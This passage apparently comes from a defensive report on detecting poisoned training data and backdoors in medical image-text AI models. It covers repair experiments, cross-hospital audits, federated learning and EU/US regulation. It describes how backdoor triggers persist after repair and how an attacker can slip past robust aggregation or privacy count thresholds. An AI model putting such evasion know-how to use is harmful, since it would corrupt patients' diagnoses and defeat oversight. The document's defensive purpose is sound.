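The best medical evidence comes from *BAPLe++*, which tested four models on six collections of chest X-rays or tissue slides. Its repair trains a new prompt on a small clean set and pushes it away from the backdoored one. Attack success fell from 82–100% to 5–67%, usually with little loss of clean accuracy. Results varied widely between models. After repair, MedCLIP misread 5% of the COVID-19 films with the trigger, while BiomedCLIP still misread 54%.

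In these tests the attacker trained only the prompt, and the underlying model was clean. A poisoned corpus would affect the model itself, so a new prompt might not remove the backdoor. Moving the old prompt to another model would not help either, because prompts backdoored on MedCLIP worked almost as well on BiomedCLIP.

Other medical results are weaker. Jin and colleagues found that distorting the films at test time barely helped. Han and colleagues' repair mostly produced a better classifier, and they didn't test it on a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem for AI models generally.

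In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger, so they could measure whether the repair had worked. A hospital that has found false reports but no trigger can't measure this, and high accuracy on clean data after a repair would not show that the backdoor was gone. The hospital should retrain without the suspect batch if it can, and repair the model only if it knows the trigger or has no clean corpus to retrain on.

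## Checking across hospitals that cannot pool their records

Many hospital groups can't pool their records because of privacy law, contracts or caution. The team that builds the model may then receive de-identified pairs with no link to the originals, or no pairs at all if the hospitals train the model jointly without sharing data. Only the hospital that supplied a pair can trace it back to the patient's record, because neither the builder nor the other hospitals can see its archive.

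### Who can check what

Some checks, such as whether a report belongs to a film, need the hospital's own archive, but others only work across hospitals. An odd phrase that appears 25 times among one hospital's 100,000 reports looks like one radiologist's habit. If it appears 25 times at each of three hospitals, always in normal reports, only someone who adds up the counts would notice that there are 75 such pairs, which is the planning target for a backdoor in most hospital corpora.

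| Question | What the checker needs | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does this report belong to this film and patient? | Examination numbers and the original archive | The hospital |
| Did de-identification or conversion change the pair? | The files from before and after | The hospital |
| Did a doctor later correct the report? | Every version of the report | The hospital |
| Does the film show what the report describes? | The pair itself | The hospital, or a builder who receives pairs |
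| Does an odd phrase or mark recur at several hospitals? | Counts from each hospital | The builder |
| Does one hospital record far fewer enlarged hearts than similar ones? | Diagnosis rates from each hospital | The builder |
| Did two hospitals supply the same film? | Hashes made in the same way | The builder |

Giving each pair a random number can connect the two groups of checks. The hospital keeps the list that links the numbers to patients, so the builder can ask the hospital to look up pair 48,213 without learning whose film it is.

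### Training together without sharing data

In joint training, usually called federated learning, the builder sends every hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own pairs and returns the new parameters. The builder averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more pairs, and sends the result out for another round:

$$w_{\text{new}}=\sum_h\frac{N_h}{N}\,w_h$$

Here $w_h$ is the set of parameters from hospital $h$, $N_h$ is its number of pairs and $N$ is the total.

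The builder can inspect these parameters but not the reports or films behind them. One safeguard, Byzantine-robust aggregation, limits the influence of hospitals whose parameters differ sharply from the rest. Suppose five hospitals change one parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 9. The average change is 2.6, but the median is 1.0, so using the median nearly removes the outlier's effect. However, a careful attacker would send 1.1 instead of 9, and an honest children's hospital might send an unusual value. Abtahi and colleagues consider such safeguards inadequate against attackers who keep their changes within the normal range. Some privacy systems also show the builder only the combined total, which prevents the builder from comparing individual hospitals.

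Abtahi and colleagues don't report how often any method detects a hospital that contributes poisoned data. Their only evidence on joint training comes from a simulation with language models, which measured how often the attack succeeded. They estimate that poisoned data from one hospital in a joint pathology project would go unnoticed for more than a year, but they base this on expert judgement.

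They also give an example in which one of 50 hospitals contributes 20,000 samples, 250 of them poisoned. The poisoned samples make up 0.025% of the joint data, which they call "entirely invisible to statistical anomaly detection", but about 1.25% of that hospital's own data. A reviewer who recognized every altered report would have a 95% chance of finding at least one by checking 238 random pairs there, which would take five to six hours at the pace of the *3D-RAD* reviewers. If all 50 hospitals did the same, their reviewers would check 11,900 pairs in total, about as many as a pooled corpus of a million would need, and no record would leave its hospital. Reviewers who catch only 40% of altered reports would need to read about 600 pairs at each hospital, which would take 12 to 16 hours.

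Abtahi and colleagues propose a further safeguard, MEDLEY, which runs several different models on the same cases and flags disagreements. In joint training, staff would track which hospital's model disagrees most with the others. Expert radiologists differ on about 3% to 5% of cases, so some disagreement is normal. Staff would therefore look for disagreements that cluster in one patient group or after one update. Nobody has validated this use of MEDLEY, and it would miss a backdoor if the test films lacked the trigger.

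### Does privacy law prevent detection?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law can help an attacker avoid detection. Detecting a coordinated attack may require comparing records across many patients and hospitals. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restrict such comparisons unless patients consent or the hospital has another legal ground. Hospitals may need to make the comparison to get the evidence that would justify it.

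Abtahi and colleagues' main example is a group of recruits who book real appointments and describe scripted symptoms, which an AI note-taker adds to their health records. Each record accurately describes a visit, so only a comparison between patients could expose the plan. Abtahi and colleagues give this scenario low confidence and list no precedent for it. Most corruption in an image-text corpus differs in that a reader can find it in one patient's file, as when a report denies pneumonia that is visible in the image.

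US law seems to allow that check. HIPAA's Privacy Rule lets a hospital use its own records for "health care operations", which include quality assessment, auditing and fraud detection. Comparing exported reports with the original films probably qualifies, though a hospital that treats the work as research may need an ethics board's approval. The hospital can share a limited data set with outside partners under a data use agreement, leaving out names and record numbers but keeping real dates. It can also give each de-identified record a code and keep the key, as long as the code isn't derived from the patient's details, so it can use a random pair number but not a hash of the patient's record number.

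Abtahi and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring explicit consent for automated pattern analysis that has legal or other significant effects. However, the article on automated decisions covers decisions about a person that a machine makes alone, and flagging a report for a radiologist to reread decides nothing about the patient. The hospital still needs a general legal ground for using the data and a separate exception for health data. The exception for the quality and safety of health care and medical devices depends on EU or national law, so whether it applies can differ between countries. Public hospitals also can't rely on the "legitimate interests" ground for their official tasks. But the GDPR requires hospitals to keep personal data accurate and protect it from unauthorised changes, which is a good argument for checking it.

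Abtahi and colleagues describe the obstacles as operational hurdles "rather than insurmountable legal barriers". A hospital still has to document its purpose, limit access and get legal advice, and many avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the delay in finding poisoned data comes from privacy law and how much from hospitals not looking.

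The same uncertainty affects their projection for the European Health Data Space, a scheme for reusing health data across the 27 EU countries. They expect privacy protections to delay detection there by 12 to 24 months, but the EU is still building the system. They also expect its size to help detection, since differences between countries' results could expose an attack.

### Dividing the work

Hospitals and the builder can share the checking without pooling records. The arrangement below combines established methods, but no published study appears to have tested the full arrangement on medical image-text data.

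The builder writes one sampling protocol, with the strata, the sample sizes and a definition of each type of error. Every hospital numbers its pairs and submits a hash of each one. After that, the hospitals and the builder together generate a random number. Each hospital combines the random number with each pair's number, hashes the results and reviews the pairs with the lowest values. Anyone with the list of numbers can repeat the draw, so a hospital can't secretly replace a pair it doesn't want reviewed. It could still leave poisoned pairs off the list and train on them. To catch this in joint training, an auditor would have to visit and rerun random blocks of the training, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* suggests for training companies.

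Local reviewers compare each sampled pair with the original image and report. They shouldn't belong to the team that exported the data. If someone altered the hospital's record before the export, the two copies will match, so the reviewers also have to judge whether the report fits the image.

If the builder supplies the planted errors, every hospital takes the same test and the results are comparable. But a pair from another hospital would stand out, because its style is unfamiliar and the local archive has no original for it. The builder can use such pairs to test only whether reviewers catch errors by reading. To also test whether they check pairs against the archive, it can send instructions to swap the reports of two randomly chosen pairs in a copy of the review queue. Someone at the hospital who is not on the review team makes the swap, but that person could warn the reviewers and inflate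 the results.

Each hospital then reports, for every stratum, how many pairs it holds, how many it reviewed, how many errors of each type it found and how many planted errors it caught. A digital signature shows who sent the counts and that nobody changed them in transit, but not that they are correct.

Even hashes can reveal patient information. Many normal reports use exactly the same template, so anyone who hashes the template can pick out every pair that uses it. Hashing the report and image together prevents this, because an outsider can't guess the image. Hospitals can still use the separate pixel hashes to find duplicate images, but only if both converted the film in the same way.

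Summary statistics, such as report lengths, diagnosis rates and phrase counts, let the builder compare hospitals. Small counts are a privacy risk, because a single case of a rare disease in one month may identify the patient. But if every hospital withholds counts below 11 and a trigger phrase appears in 10 reports at each of eight hospitals, the corpus has 80 poisoned pairs and the builder sees no count for the phrase.

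The hospitals can hide their individual counts by adding random numbers that cancel out. Say a phrase appears 7 times at hospital A, 9 times at B and 8 times at C. A and B secretly agree on the number 40, which A adds to its count and B subtracts. B and C do the same with 15, and A and C with 22. The builder receives 69, −16 and −29, which add up to 24, the true total. (Real systems use much larger random numbers.) The builder doesn't learn which hospital has the phrase, so it has to ask all three to look for it. Any two hospitals could work out the third's count by subtracting their own from the total. One false count would also make the total wrong without anyone noticing.

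### When a hospital can't be trusted

A hospital's report that it reviewed 238 pairs and found nothing wrong may be false, either because the hospital is dishonest or because an intruder controls the account that submits the report. Outsiders can guard against both by repeating some of the review inside the hospital's own system.

Spreading outside review across all the hospitals works better than concentrating it on a few. For example, say one of the 50 hospitals has all 250 poisoned pairs, and outside reviewers can read about 1,200 pairs in total and recognize every poisoned pair they read. If they read 24 pairs at every hospital, they have a 26% chance of finding at least one poisoned pair. If they read 238 at each of five randomly chosen hospitals, the chance is under 10%, because they will probably not visit the hospital with the poisoned pairs.

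Hospitals could also review one another's samples through a remote connection. This adds no reading time, and an attacker would need help from a second hospital to hide a finding. It requires access agreements, though, and reviewers may mistake another hospital's habits for errors. If an intruder has also changed the archive, the reviewers will see false originals, so they should compare a few with backups.

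### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act is the most explicit about training data. Under the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, suppliers of high-risk AI must use data that is representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". They must also manage the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, and consider where the system will be used. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* reproduces the Act's explanatory note, which extends the quality standard to labels. Under the note, suppliers may use privacy-preserving techniques and have outside firms verify the data, so the Act treats privacy and checking as compatible.

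The Act also has a special permission to use sensitive data such as health records, but only to check for bias and only if the data isn't passed to other parties. Hospitals therefore can't use it to justify pooling records to look for poisoning.

Poisoning comes under the Act's security rule. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, to be used "where appropriate". The Act therefore names the threat, though Abtahi and colleagues are right that it doesn't specify a test for attacks. The rule begins with "unauthorised third parties", a term that doesn't fit a records clerk who has permission to edit reports well. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that robustness research in machine learning, by contrast, covers both deliberate and accidental faults in training data. The Joint Research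 Centre (2023), the Commission's research service, concluded from the proposed Act that safeguards outside the model could help suppliers meet the security requirement in some cases.

Neither rule applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 August 2028 as the date they start to apply to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the data and security duties in those cases.

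Medical devices may be taken out of this part of the Act. The European Parliament (2025) summarises a Commission proposal to simplify device law. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the change would remove the high-risk duties from medical devices but let the Commission add specific rules later. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee backed removing overlapping requirements and asked for tailored rules, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German product-testing companies with a commercial interest in independent testing, warned the same day that exemptions could create new risks for patients. The committee's vote doesn't change the law, so the 2028 date still stands.

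The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in 2025 as non-binding draft guidance, and it was still a draft in July 2026. It names data poisoning as a threat, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. Abtahi and colleagues criticise the FDA for concentrating on declining performance rather than attacks, but they cite guidance older than this draft.

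HLC's *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, written by a law firm, reports a dramatic increase in FDA questions about data control and poisoning, even for devices that never connect to the internet, but gives no count.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published an updated taxonomy of attacks on AI in 2025. It distinguishes poisoning that damages a model generally from targeted poisoning and backdoors, and treats direct tampering with the model as a separate type. Hospitals and suppliers can use it as a shared vocabulary, but it isn't an audit procedure.

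None of these texts specifies how many pairs to review, how many errors a check must catch, or whether to test the images, the reports and the match between them separately. A supplier that checked only the images could therefore argue that it had taken appropriate measures. Technical standards could supply some of this detail in Europe, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed its rules.
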